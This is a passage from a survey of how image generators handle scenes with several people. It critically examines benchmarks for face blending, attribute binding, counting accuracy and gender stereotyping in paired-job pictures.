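The test has 375 samples for each of these group sizes, so chance alone could move a figure by about five points. Flux-Dev, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 stay close to the baseline, with scores that fall with group size about as much as one would expect from more opportunities for error. RV-1.5, OmniGen and Stable Diffusion 3.5 do considerably worse than the baseline with five people, so larger groups seem to cause them some additional difficulty.

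The calculation treats every mistake as a missing face, although an unwanted bystander also makes the count wrong. Some of the mistakes may come from the face detector rather than the generator. Flux-Dev averages 63.9% over all five group sizes, which implies only about 75% for one and two people, and Flux can surely draw one person more often than that. It is more likely that the detector misses some faces, because many of the prompts describe activities in which a face can be hard to see, such as a cook looking down at a pan.

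In the task that supplies faces, the count accuracy of GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's 2025 model, was 90.7% for two people, 91.8% for three, 89.5% for four and 75.3% for five. If errors for each person were independent, the two-person rate would predict 78% for five, close to the actual result. The pattern is still odd, because accuracy barely changed up to four people and then fell by 14 points, so a test that stopped at four would have shown no effect of group size.

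Identity similarity, a measure of likeness, also fell between two and five people, from 60.8 to 35.2 for OmniGen and from 31.8 to 24.9 for GPT-Image-1. A missing person scores zero on this measure, and OmniGen's count accuracy fell from 88.0% to 23.2% between three and four people, so missing people may account for much of its decline in similarity. They can't easily explain GPT-Image-1's four-point drop in similarity between two and four people, because its count accuracy barely changed, but smaller faces might.

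None of these measures checks attribute binding directly. To calculate identity similarity, the researchers pair the generated faces with the reference faces in whichever way gives the best total, so two people could exchange clothes or places without changing the score. The action questions come closer to testing binding. For a prompt in which two of five carol singers hold song books, the vision-language model checks whether two people are holding them, but an image with the books in the wrong two people's hands would still pass. Flux-Dev scored 92.6 when everyone did the same thing and 83.0 when people did different things, and GPT-Image-1 scored 97.0 and 91.1, so dividing up the actions evidently makes the task harder.

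Borse and colleagues also looked for demographic bias by comparing how well each system preserved the likenesses of people from different groups. GPT-Image-1 scored higher for people over 60 (30.8) than for young adults (26.0). UniPortrait, an open system that works from reference faces, scored higher for young adults (40.7) than for people over 60 (30.7). Regional-PuLID, another open system, scored 52.6 for East Asian faces and 44.1 for Black faces. It scored 52.5 for women and 42.3 for men.

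These differences vary from system to system and follow no common pattern. They also come from pictures that each show one person, so they don't show whether anyone's likeness suffers more in a group scene. The face-recognition model used for scoring may work better for some groups of people than others, which could explain part of the differences.

### Two to seven people

The researchers noticed that text-only generators tend to give everyone in a group a similar age, race and gender. An overlapping team created a second test, DiverseHumans, to check for repeated faces (Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*). It has 1,200 prompts, 200 for each group size from two to seven.

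Count accuracy is measured as before. Unique Face Accuracy is the share of images in which no two faces match. A face-recognition model turns each face into a vector, and two faces match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.5.

| Model | Count accuracy | Unique Face Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 90.5% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 79.8% | 49.0% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 72.3% | 57.2% |
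| Flux-Dev | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| HiDream-I1 | 57.9% | 32.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 55.3% | 69.1% |

GPT-Image-1 gets the number of people wrong in about one in ten prompts. The prompts average 4.5 people, so a generator that got each person right 97.8% of the time, independently, would have the same count accuracy.

Unique Face Accuracy needs a different baseline because the chance of a repeated face grows with the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, which is one for two people and 21 for seven. If each pair has a 2% chance of matching, 98% of two-person pictures pass but only 65% of seven-person pictures do. On the rough assumption that all pairs are equally and independently likely to match, the averages in the table correspond to match rates of about 2% per pair for GPT-Image-1, 7% for Nano Banana and 10% for Flux-Dev, a wider gap than the headline scores show.

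An image can also score well on this measure by leaving people out. A picture with one face can't contain a repeat, so it passes even if the prompt asked for seven people. This may partly explain why Stable Diffusion 3.5 has the lowest count accuracy in the table but the second-highest Unique Face Accuracy. When the researchers trained a model to avoid repeats without also rewarding the right count, it learned to draw fewer people.

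As a check on Unique Face Accuracy, 25 people chose the image with less similar faces from each of 22 pairs. Their choices agreed perfectly with the measure. But each pair compared ordinary Flux with a version trained to avoid repeated faces, so the differences were probably obvious. The study doesn't show how well the 0.5 cut-off handles siblings or other people who look alike.

A repeated face could mean that one person's features leaked to another, or that the generator used the same default face twice. Four prompt wordings, each used in a quarter of the prompts, help to separate these explanations. Nano Banana's Unique Face Accuracy was 41.5% with no instruction about diversity, 70.8% with a request for "diverse faces", 38.3% with one ethnicity for the whole group, and 78.3% with an ethnicity for each person.

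Many of Nano Banana's repeats therefore look like defaults, which it can avoid when the prompt asks for variety. Flux-Dev benefited much less, scoring 47.8% with no instruction, 41.7% with "diverse faces" and 56.3% with individual ethnicities. Part of the improvement with individual ethnicities could come from the scoring, since a face-recognition model may rate people of different ethnicities as less alike. The test doesn't check whether each requested ethnicity appears.

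Another measure in the test, Global Identity Spread, is the number of distinct faces across all the images divided by the number of people requested. GPT-Image-1 scored 89.8%, Flux-Dev 50.5% and Nano Banana 42.7%. Low scores suggest that a generator reuses faces in separate images, where one person can't have influenced another. The score also falls when people are missing from the images, and it can fall when the method of grouping faces treats two quite different faces as one identity because a chain of intermediate faces connects them.

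The two tests of people also give conflicting results on how hard large groups are. Flux-Dev's count accuracy was 70.8% on DiverseHumans and 61.8% on MultiHuman-Testbench, even though the DiverseHumans groups are larger. DiverseHumans prompts often specify clear faces, smiles and professional portraits, whereas MultiHuman-Testbench prompts specify activities. Evidently, what people are doing can affect the score more than how many there are.

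### Prompts with several requirements

General tests of prompt-following cover more kinds of attributes, but they mostly use objects rather than people. An older one, GenEval, has become less useful because generators have improved and its automatic judge makes mistakes on their pictures. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow prompts more closely, reports that GPT-5.5 rated 190 of 227 EPIC images correct after GenEval had marked them all wrong. Some of the errors counted against generators in older comparisons may therefore be the judge's mistakes.

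Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 in 2025 to deal with this problem. It covers objects, attributes, counts, positions and verbs, and groups prompts by the number of individual requirements they contain. When the DiverseHumans team ran it on Flux-Dev, the model scored 61.4 on prompts with three requirements, 39.6 with four, 27.5 with five, 29.2 with six and 8.7 with seven or more. If these scores represent the chance of meeting every requirement, and errors were independent and as frequent per requirement as in the three-requirement prompts, the model would have scored 52 with four requirements and 44 with five.

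Flux-Dev falls well short of that baseline, but the requirements aren't equally difficult. It scored 89.2 on objects, 67.2 on attributes and 19.0 on verbs. If longer prompts contain more verbs, their scores would fall faster than the baseline even if the requirements didn't interfere with each other. A fair comparison would test the same requirements separately and together.

*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by scoring each object's attributes and averaging over the objects. If errors are independent, adding objects should not change this average, because it measures p, the chance of getting one object right, rather than pⁿ, the chance of getting all n right. *SANEval* tests six closed models, including GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana, and the table gives their mean score on a scale from 0 to 1.

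| Attribute | 1 object | 2 objects | 3–5 objects | 6–10 objects | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Texture | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Shape | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Average colour accuracy per object hardly changes up to five objects, so in an ordinary-sized group picture, most of the decline in whole-image colour accuracy would come from having more objects. Shape accuracy falls as soon as a second object is added. However, a missing object scores zero, so these averages combine omission with misbinding. Objects in crowded pictures are also smaller and harder for the detector to find.

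The general downward trend is more credible than any particular score, because the automatic scores correlate only weakly with human ratings. On 500 images, the correlation was 0.222 with rounded human ratings and 0.104 without the rounding, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Human raters gave GPT-Image-1 a summary score of 0.97 for colour, while the automatic system gave it 0.59. An audit found that 96.6% of the objects the system reported were correct, but it didn't count the objects the system missed.

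SANEval would also work poorly on prompts about people. One step groups synonyms so that the detector recognizes more objects, and its instructions list "boy", "girl" and "child" as words to group under "person". If a prompt describes a boy in a red coat and a girl in a blue one, this could erase the distinction between boy and girl, which a binding test needs. The instructions for listing objects also exclude clothing unless it is the main focus of the prompt.

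### Whether scaling can fix the problem

Vatsa and colleagues argue that these failures come from the basic design of current generators, so making the models larger won't remove them. Attention produces continuous weights and has no step that counts people or checks whether each requirement is met. Hard cases are also rare in the training data, where scenes with more than five objects make up less than 2% of samples. They also point out that arranging many objects under many constraints is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

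The point about NP-hardness has little relevance to fitting four people into a picture, because it concerns the worst cases of large problems.

A more relevant claim is that counting errors grow in proportion to n^β, with β between 1.2 and 1.5. Independent errors can't grow that fast, because 1 − pⁿ grows at most in proportion to n. The claim would be good evidence of interference if it were true in general, but it doesn't hold for every model. Between three and five people in MultiHuman-Testbench, β is about 0.9 for Flux-Dev and 1.2 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

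The survey's claim about scaling relies on 2023 and 2024 reports about DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. Models have improved a lot since the early versions of Stable Diffusion. With five people and no reference images, count accuracy rises from 7.4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 46.4% for Flux-Dev. GPT-Image-1 reached 75.3% on a task that also required reproducing five supplied faces.

Results for 2026 models come from harder prompts about objects and scenes. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts that they expected the best generators to fail, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which a model meets every hard requirement.

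| Model | All tasks | Quantity and precision | Long-range consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 17.1 | 24.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

The last column is the most relevant to mixed-up attributes, because it includes keeping a comic character's hat, clothes and rings the same from panel to panel. The scores are low by design and don't mean that GPT-Image-2.5 usually fails to draw four people, so the trend is more informative. OpenAI's overall score on tasks that combine requirements almost tripled in three releases, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's claim that newer models suffer the same collapse. Open models improved less consistently, and FLUX.2 dev scored 3.5, the same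 as FLUX.1 dev.

However, something other than size may have produced the gains. Hu and colleagues kept the same image model, GPT-Image-2.5, but had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite its prompts. The overall score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, and the quantity score rose from 13.2 to 24.3. GPT-6 Astra, which writes code that draws the picture, scored 40.5 overall and 40.8 on quantity, although its pictures were less attractive. Both results fit the survey's recommendation to add explicit reasoning to image generation.

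On DiverseHumans, further training raised Flux-Dev's count accuracy from 70.8% to 92.4% without any change to its architecture, so the architecture can't have been the main obstacle for groups of up to seven. These tests therefore don't show that the image models themselves have reached a limit. The survey may still be right that model size alone isn't enough. To test that, researchers would have to train small and large versions of one model on the same data and compare how quickly each gets worse as the group grows.

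## Tests that supply a picture of each person

When a test supplies only a written prompt, a repeated face could come from leakage or from the model's default face. A reference image helps researchers tell these apart because it shows what a person, such as the woman in the red coat, should look like. They can then measure whether the generated woman looks less like the real woman and whether she looks more like the real man.

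The second measurement tests directly for interference, because a generator that is only bad at faces would make the woman look like a stranger, not like the man.

### Rebuilding real group photographs

The most detailed test of this kind is MultiBind, by Tian and colleagues. It contains 508 real photographs of 1,527 people. Of these photographs, 118 show two people, 269 show three and 121 show four.

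The researchers cut each person out of a photograph and had Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model, redraw them at full length, standing in a standard pose with a standard expression. A second Google model checked the results, with up to 50 attempts allowed, and human reviewers looked at those that passed. The researchers then removed everyone from the photograph and filled in the background. They also compiled a description of each original photograph, averaging 474 words, with a separate block for each person. A generator receives the redrawn people, the empty background and the description, and has to reproduce the original photograph.

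With this design, the generator must take each person's face and clothes from the reference images, but their pose and expression from the text, because the redrawn people all have standard poses and expressions. If the woman was laughing in the original, the generator has to take the laugh from her block of the description and apply it only to her.

To score a picture, software finds the people in it and pairs them with the real people from left to right. Specialized models then compare faces, appearance (mainly clothes and hair), poses and expressions separately.

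### Reading the similarity matrices

For each kind of attribute, the comparison produces a matrix with one row per generated person and one column per real person. Take a photograph of the woman and the man, with invented scores for facial similarity and a semicolon between rows:

S_gt = [1, 0.2; 0.2, 1]

S_gen = [0.7, 0.5; 0.2, 0.9]

Δ = S_gen − S_gt = [−0.3, 0.3; 0, −0.1]

As before, subtracting S_gt removes the resemblance between the real people. In the top row of the result, the woman's resemblance to herself has fallen by 0.3 and her resemblance to the man has risen by 0.3. In the bottom row, the man has changed slightly but looks no more like her, so the influence went only from his face to hers.

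To turn these numbers into error types, the researchers labelled 3,664 pairs of people by hand and chose the cut-offs that best reproduced the labels. For faces, a generated person counts as consistent with the original if the diagonal entry is at least −0.91, and as confused with someone else if the entry for that person is at least 0.11. By these rules, both people in the example are consistent with their originals, but the woman is also confused with the man. Writing 1 for each entry that meets its cut-off and 0 for the rest gives [1, 1; 0, 1].

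The four error types have exact definitions in terms of these matches:

- Drift: a generated person matches nobody, neither their own original nor anyone else's.
- Blending: at least one generated person matches two or more real people.
- Dominance: exactly one real person matches all the generated people.
- Swap: at least one person is confused with another, but nobody, real or generated, has more than one match.

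The example counts as blending, because the generated woman matches both reference people, and also as dominance, because the reference man matches both generated people. Dominance is a strong word here, since the generated woman still looks more like the reference woman than like the reference man. If the generated man had also matched the reference woman, the picture would count only as blending, because dominance requires that only one reference person match everyone.

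The definition of a swap is also broad. A picture counts as a swap if the woman gets the man's face and the man comes out as a stranger, even though he received nothing from her. Because the software pairs people from left to right, it also counts a swap when two people are drawn perfectly but stand in each other's places. This is an error, since the description specifies where people stand, but neither person has the wrong face or clothes.

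### Faces mix more often than clothes

Tian and colleagues tested three closed models and three open ones. Each generated person counts as correct, confused with someone else or drifted, so the three face columns in the table add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Model | Appearance correct | Face correct | Face confused | Face drifted | Pictures with face blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 95.4% | 84.0% | 13.1% | 2.8% | 25.3% |
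| GPT-Image-1.5 | 94.5% | 82.3% | 12.8% | 4.9% | 24.4% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 91.8% | 58.6% | 36.1% | 5.3% | 53.7% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 78.0% | 38.7% | 15.6% | 45.6% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 48.4% | 43.7% | 36.2% | 20.1% | 31.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 57.5% | 41.9% | 30.7% | 27.5% | 26.5% |

The best models nearly always put the right clothes on the right person, but they are less reliable with faces. Nano Banana Pro got 95.4% of people right for appearance and 84.0% for faces. Its blending rate of 25.3% is higher than its confusion rate because one blended face counts against the whole picture, and the average picture has three people.

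Seedream 4.5 and HunyuanImage fail in opposite ways. Seedream usually keeps some of each person's features but mixes in somebody else's, and more than half of its pictures contain a blended face. (Five of the seven researchers list ByteDance, which makes Seedream, as an affiliation, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its poor result.) HunyuanImage has the lowest blending rate of the six models, but only because its faces often resemble nobody in the photograph. A test that measured only how well each face matched its reference would miss this difference, and a test that measured only blending would rank HunyuanImage first.

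A generated face can count as "correct" even if it bears little resemblance to the real person. Real people score 1 against themselves, so a cut-off of −0.91 accepts a generated face with a similarity of 0.09. Nano Banana Pro's faces averaged 0.34, whereas the DiverseHumans test required 0.5 to treat two faces as the same. Small images may partly explain the low similarity, since half of the photographs measure 500 pixels or less on their longer side, which leaves few pixels for each face.

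Some of the confusion could also be coincidence, because a face that changes at random will sometimes end up closer to another person in the photograph. HunyuanImage's results suggest roughly how often this happens. Its faces scored an average of only 0.08 against their originals, and 15.6% of them counted as confused with someone else. Some of those cases may be real mixing. The rates for Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 are no higher, so they could also be largely coincidence, but Seedream's 36.1% is much harder to explain this way. Comparing each generated face with people from unrelated photographs would show how much confusion to expect by chance.

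Another possible explanation for the swaps in the weaker models is that whole people changed places. Qwen-Image-Edit swapped faces in 17.1% of pictures and appearance in 22.9%, while OmniGen2 swapped faces in 18.2% and appearance in 18.9%. Whole-person swaps would produce similar rates for faces and clothes, although separate errors could too. For the three closed models, both rates were at most 3.2%.

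Expressions and poses went wrong in different ways. Nano Banana Pro got only 68.0% of poses right, but nearly all its errors were drift, and it confused one person's pose with another's just 1.2% of the time. Expressions hardly drifted in the closed models, but these models blended expressions in 9.4% to 13.6% of their pictures, and OmniGen2 did so in 50.2%. For example, if the description asks for one person to smile, the others may smile too.

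Nano Banana Pro might have had an advantage, since it also drew most of the reference images. To check, the researchers redrew the references for a smaller set of photographs with GPT-Image-1.5 and then with Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro's face score fell from 85.6% with its own references to 76.2% with GPT-Image-1.5's and 80.9% with Seedream's. But GPT-Image-1.5 also did best with Nano Banana Pro's references and worst with its own, which is good evidence that drawing the references did not give Nano Banana Pro an advantage. The exact rates still depend on the references. Seedream's face blending, for example, ranged from 36.7% to 51.3% across the three sets.

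The researchers compared the models only on people whom all six had drawn, so missing people don't affect these rates. The software found 1,294 of 1,305 people in the pictures from Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, but only 1,038 in OmniGen2's. Scenes where the weaker models left somebody out therefore count for less, and those may also be the scenes where the stronger models mix people up.

The human labels provide a check on the similarity scores. When human annotators label one generated face as confused with another person's and a second face as not confused, the similarity score ranks the two correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two vision-language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, scored 69% and 61% on the same task. For confused clothing, the similarity score reached 90% and the two models 76% and 72%. The similarity scores beat both models in seven of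 the eight comparisons, all except the one on whether a person had kept their own expression. General-purpose models of that generation were evidently poor at detecting when one person's face had influenced another's.

MultiBind provides strong evidence that some generators mix people's features. It doesn't show whether mixing gets worse as the group grows, because it reports combined results for photographs of two, three and four people.

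### Testing up to ten subjects

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested larger groups in *When Identities Collapse* (2026). They wrote 75 prompts, each with two, four, six, eight or ten subjects, using both people and animals. The subjects stand apart in a third of the prompts, one partly hides another in a third, and they touch, for example by hugging, in the rest. Three research models built for combining reference images (MOSAIC, XVerse and PSR) each generated three images per prompt.

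The main measure is the Subject Collapse Rate, the share of subjects whose reference image has a similarity below 0.4 with the generated picture.

| Subjects | MOSAIC | XVerse | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| 4 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| 6 | 90.7% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| 8 | 94.7% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% |

The measure compares the entire group picture with each single-person reference, and even a flawless picture of ten people doesn't look much like a portrait of any one of them. It therefore can't support the researchers' conclusion that the models show a catastrophic loss of identity in large groups.

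A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the vector for a group picture is the average of its subjects' vectors, which have equal length and zero similarity to one another. Then the similarity between a perfect group picture and any one reference is 1/√N, where N is the number of subjects. That is 0.71 for two subjects, 0.50 for four, 0.41 for six and 0.35 for eight. With a cut-off of 0.4, every subject in a perfect eight-person picture would count as collapsed.

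Real image vectors aren't simple averages, and MOSAIC's mean similarity fell faster than averaging would predict, from 0.425 with two subjects to 0.110 with ten. Some of that drop may well be lost identity. But the study didn't compare these scores with scores for correct group pictures, such as real photographs of the same people together and apart, so we can't tell how much of the drop is lost identity and how much comes from the measure.

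The researchers scored whole pictures because it is hard to separate people who overlap. From looking at the results, they also describe clothing and facial features passing between neighbours, and large groups filled with copies of one person. In one example, two women of different ethnicities shake hands. MOSAIC kept them distinct, while XVerse and PSR mixed their features. These observations are better evidence of mixing than the collapse rates, although they don't show how often it happens. The published rates average over the three kinds of scene, so they don't show whether physical contact makes the problem worse.

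### Asking people to judge

In a second benchmark, *MIBE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers and six others replaced the similarity cut-off with human judgement. Its prompts ask for two, four, six or eight subjects, drawn from 30 synthetic people and 50 animals, foods and other objects. A two-subject prompt might have a man in a denim jacket glance at a white mug. The eight-subject version keeps him and the mug and adds three pairs, each with its own action. All the scenes take place in a white studio, so changes of setting can't affect the results.

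Two annotators, both researchers on the study, looked at each picture without knowing which generator had made it. They answered yes or no to three questions: whether every requested subject was present, whether each one matched its reference (including face, hair, top and trousers), and whether the actions and positions were right.

| Generator | Both annotators accept everything | At least one annotator accepts each criterion |
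|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Nano Banana | 19.0% | 34.9% |
| Flux.2 (small version) | 4.6% | 18.4% |
| GLM-Image | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| MOSAIC | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The best generator satisfied both annotators on every criterion in only 28.1% of pictures. The standard is strict, since a picture of eight subjects fails if one pair of trousers is the wrong colour. A generator that handled each subject correctly about 75% of the time would get a similar score, assuming independent errors and equal numbers of pictures at each group size.

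The large gap between the two columns also shows that the annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.85 for whether everybody was present, but only 0.56 for appearance and 0.47 for actions and positions. The generators rank in the same order in both columns, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages. However, Nano Banana and MOSAIC received a different set of prompts from the other four.

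Chen and colleagues noticed that omission and misbinding often occur together. In one Seedream picture, a man in a black suit is missing, and his tie and formal shirt appear on a man who should be wearing only his own bomber jacket. A tally of missing people would record only the omission, not the second man's incorrect clothes. When a prompt gave one person two actions, Nano Banana sometimes made the opposite error and drew that person twice, with each copy performing one action.

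The annotators also found that pictures with more subjects had more missing people and more mixed-up features, especially when people looked alike. This fits the interference account, but prompts with more subjects differ in other ways too. An eight-subject prompt has four actions or spatial relations, compared with one in a two-subject prompt, and look-alikes are more common. The figures below come from the researchers' larger set of 60,000 prompts, which includes many of the prompts used in the human test.

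| The scene contains at least two people who share | 2 subjects | 8 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Age band | 10.8% | 76.3% |
| A grey T-shirt | 2.6% | 34.4% |
| Jeans | 10.4% | 69.0% |

The researchers included look-alikes so that generators couldn't tell people apart by their clothes alone. Worse results with eight subjects could come from the size of the group, the additional actions or the additional resemblance. The combined effect is of practical interest because real groups often contain people who look alike, but a cleaner test of group size would keep the same two people and the same action and add bystanders who look nothing like them.

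Synthetic references may also make the task easier than for someone who uploads a photograph. In a smaller follow-up with new subjects, 47.2% of Nano Banana pictures passed on appearance with synthetic references, compared with 30.6% with real photographs. The share of pictures that included everybody hardly changed. Annotators agreed poorly about appearance for the other two generators in this follow-up, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

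### Whether automatic scores agree with people

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks depend on automatic scores. Chen and colleagues took pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and references, and checked how often the picture with the better score was also the one a person preferred. The first five rows of the table cover 4,991 human judgements of pictures from four generators, and the last two cover the 4,573 of those that were about pictures of people.

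| Automatic score | What it is based on | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Differences between pixels | 39.9% |
| PickScore | General human preferences, without the references | 48.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | General human preferences, without the references | 52.0% |
| DINO | Visual resemblance to the references | 63.6% |
| MIE | A model the researchers trained for this task | 84.7% |
| ArcFace, scenes with people | Face recognition | 87.2% |
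| MIE, scenes with people | The same trained model | 85.7% |

Scores that ignore the reference images did about as well as chance, which is unsurprising because they can't measure whether the right people are in the picture. DINO was the best of twelve existing scores and matched human judgments 63.6% of the time. The Subject Collapse Rate from *When Identities Collapse* was also among the twelve, so it did no better than that.

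ArcFace, an existing face-recognition method that the researchers tested separately, slightly outperformed their own model on scenes with people. This supports using face recognition in tests like MultiBind, although ArcFace can't check whether the right person is holding the umbrella.

Each comparison involved a fixed pair of generators, and one of them usually won, so the high agreement rates are less impressive than they look. Among the pairs on which both annotators agreed, GPT-Image-1.5 beat Flux.2 90.5% of the time and Seedream 4.5 beat GLM-Image 98.3% of the time. Always choosing the usual winner would have been right for about 95% of these pairs, compared with 88.4% for the trained model. The model chose correctly in 58 of the 122 cases where the weaker generator won.

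The comparison therefore shows that some automatic scores can distinguish a good generator from a poor one. It provides much less evidence that they can distinguish good pictures from faulty ones made by the same generator, which is what someone checking individual pictures needs.

### Results for newer models

*MPIE-Bench* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on people in close contact. Its 2,500 examples come from videos. The reference frames show the people apart, and the target is a later frame in which they usually touch. About 84% of the prompts describe two people, and a few describe as many as nine.

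| Model | Facial similarity | Right number of people | Interaction, judged by a vision-language model | Interaction, judged from 3D bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.58 | 74% | 0.98–0.99 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.50 | 71% | 0.98–0.99 | 0.68 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 0.49 | 72% | 0.98–0.99 | 0.72 |

The closed models did far better than the seven open ones, none of which scored above 0.21 for facial similarity. But even the closed models often drew the wrong number of people, though most of the pictures were supposed to show only two. GPT-Image-1, an older model, drew the right number in 90.7% of two-person pictures in MultiHuman-Testbench. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become worse at this, so the difference probably comes from scenes of hugging and wrestling, in which bodies overlap, or from the vision-language model that counted the people.

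The last two columns give a reason to be careful with that kind of judge. The vision-language model gave the three closed models nearly perfect scores for contact between people, although some of the pictures contained fused limbs and bodies that passed through each other. Lin and colleagues also used software to reconstruct each body in three dimensions and check the distance and overlap between bodies. On difficult examples of contact, five human raters agreed more closely with the reconstruction than with the vision-language model.

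The facial similarity scores don't separate mixing from drift. A face that should be visible but is missing scores zero, a face that resembles nobody scores close to zero, and a blend of two faces scores somewhere between that and a full match. As in MultiHuman-Testbench, the software matches faces to references in whichever order fits, so it can miss that people have swapped clothes.

Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) tested the effect of the number of people more directly in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*. They used about 300 subjects and several recent models, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5 Pro. Facial similarity fell as they added people, and the drop was especially steep for open models that combine a separately trained add-on for each person.

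The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells a system for preserving people's likenesses, and their system scored best. It learned each person from a set of photographs, while the closed models received one reference image. The scoring also favored it, because the score measures resemblance to the average of that same set. These advantages are a reason to discount the size of its lead, but they don't affect comparisons of one model with itself under different conditions.

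Faces in larger groups may come out worse because they are smaller, rather than because of interference, and one such comparison supports this explanation. GPT-Image-2 averaged about 0.71 for larger faces but 0.56 for faces less than a tenth of the picture's height. Nano Banana 2's average fell from about 0.70 to 0.49.

When Phota's system worked with GPT-Image-2.5, similarity stayed at about 0.81 for every face size, so the software could still recognize small faces when the generator drew them accurately. Face recognition failures alone therefore don't explain the drop with the other models. Those models more likely lose personal details when they draw a face small.

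Ren and colleagues also found that likeness fell as the user kept editing a picture, even when the number of people stayed the same. GPT-Image-2's similarity score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four rounds of changes, such as new lighting, sunglasses or a wider view. A falling score in a group picture is therefore weak evidence of mixing by itself. To isolate the effect of other people, researchers would need to generate the same person alone and in a group, with the face at the same size in both, and then check whether the additional errors in the group picture match the other people's features.

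## Gender, race, age and body shape when people share a picture

The other people in a picture can also change the details that a prompt leaves open. For example, a generator might usually draw a doctor as a woman when the doctor is alone, but as a man when there is a nurse beside them. Tests on portraits would then be misleading about how the generator depicts groups, although this isn't a binding error. Most of the evidence concerns gender. There is some on race, less on age and almost none on body shape.

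### The Paired Stereotype Test

In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for pictures of two people with different jobs. They paired each of 20 jobs stereotyped as male, such as sheriff, carpenter and lawyer, with each of 20 stereotyped as female, such as nurse, secretary and librarian, once in each order. This gave 800 prompts, each asking for something like "one sheriff on the left and one nurse on the right". For comparison, they also asked for one person alone in each of the 40 jobs, three times per job.

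Three people recruited online judged whether each figure had masculine or feminine traits, and could say if they couldn't tell. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.88 for figures shown alone and 0.89 for figures shown in pairs, so a second figure in the picture didn't make the task harder for them.

The Stereotype Score summarizes the results. If M people match the stereotype for their job and N don't, the score is:

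SS = 100 × (M − N) / (M + N)

A score of 100 means everyone matches, and 0 means people match half the time. The percentages in the table are these scores converted into the share of people who match.

| Jobs | Score alone | Match alone | Score in pairs | Match in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped | −30.00 | 35% | 49.74 | 75% |
| Female-stereotyped | 50.00 | 75% | 45.00 | 73% |
| All | 10.00 | 55% | 47.38 | 74% |

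The overall score rose from 10.00 to 47.38, and the whole increase came from the male-stereotyped jobs. In one extreme case, all three construction workers pictured alone looked feminine, but 34 of the 40 pictured in pairs looked masculine. The small drop for female-stereotyped jobs could easily be chance, since it is based on only 60 pictures of people alone.

The single-person scores are imprecise. The three rounds of 40 pictures scored 20, −5 and 15, and chance could move their average by about 18 points in either direction. But chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 35% to 75% in the male-stereotyped jobs.

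The baseline is also unusual. When the scores are converted back into genders, about 70% of the people DALL·E 3 drew alone were women, as were 65% of those in male-stereotyped jobs. OpenAI's own test of DALL·E 3 found a large majority of men, though the two tests used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the product. If Wan and Chang's baseline had leaned towards men as OpenAI's did, the male-stereotyped jobs might have shown little change and the female-stereotyped jobs a large one. The finding that drawing people together mainly strengthens male stereotypes therefore depends on this unusual baseline.

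The score measures distance from an even split, which may or may not be the right target, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the pictures are realistic. In the US labour statistics that the researchers cite, 4.9% of construction workers are women. The figure in the paired pictures was 15%, which is much closer to the real share than three women out of three.

A second version of the test varied rank instead of occupation, pairing a senior role such as manager with a junior one such as intern in the same line of work. Across 216 pictures, the overall score was 18.98, compared with 4.62 for people pictured alone. Adding a second person lowered women's share of the senior roles from 64% to 40%, which raised the score for those roles from −27.78 to 20.38. Women's share of the junior roles also fell, from 69% to 59%, which made those roles less stereotyped and lowered their score from 37.04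 to 17.60.

### Why company might change a person's gender

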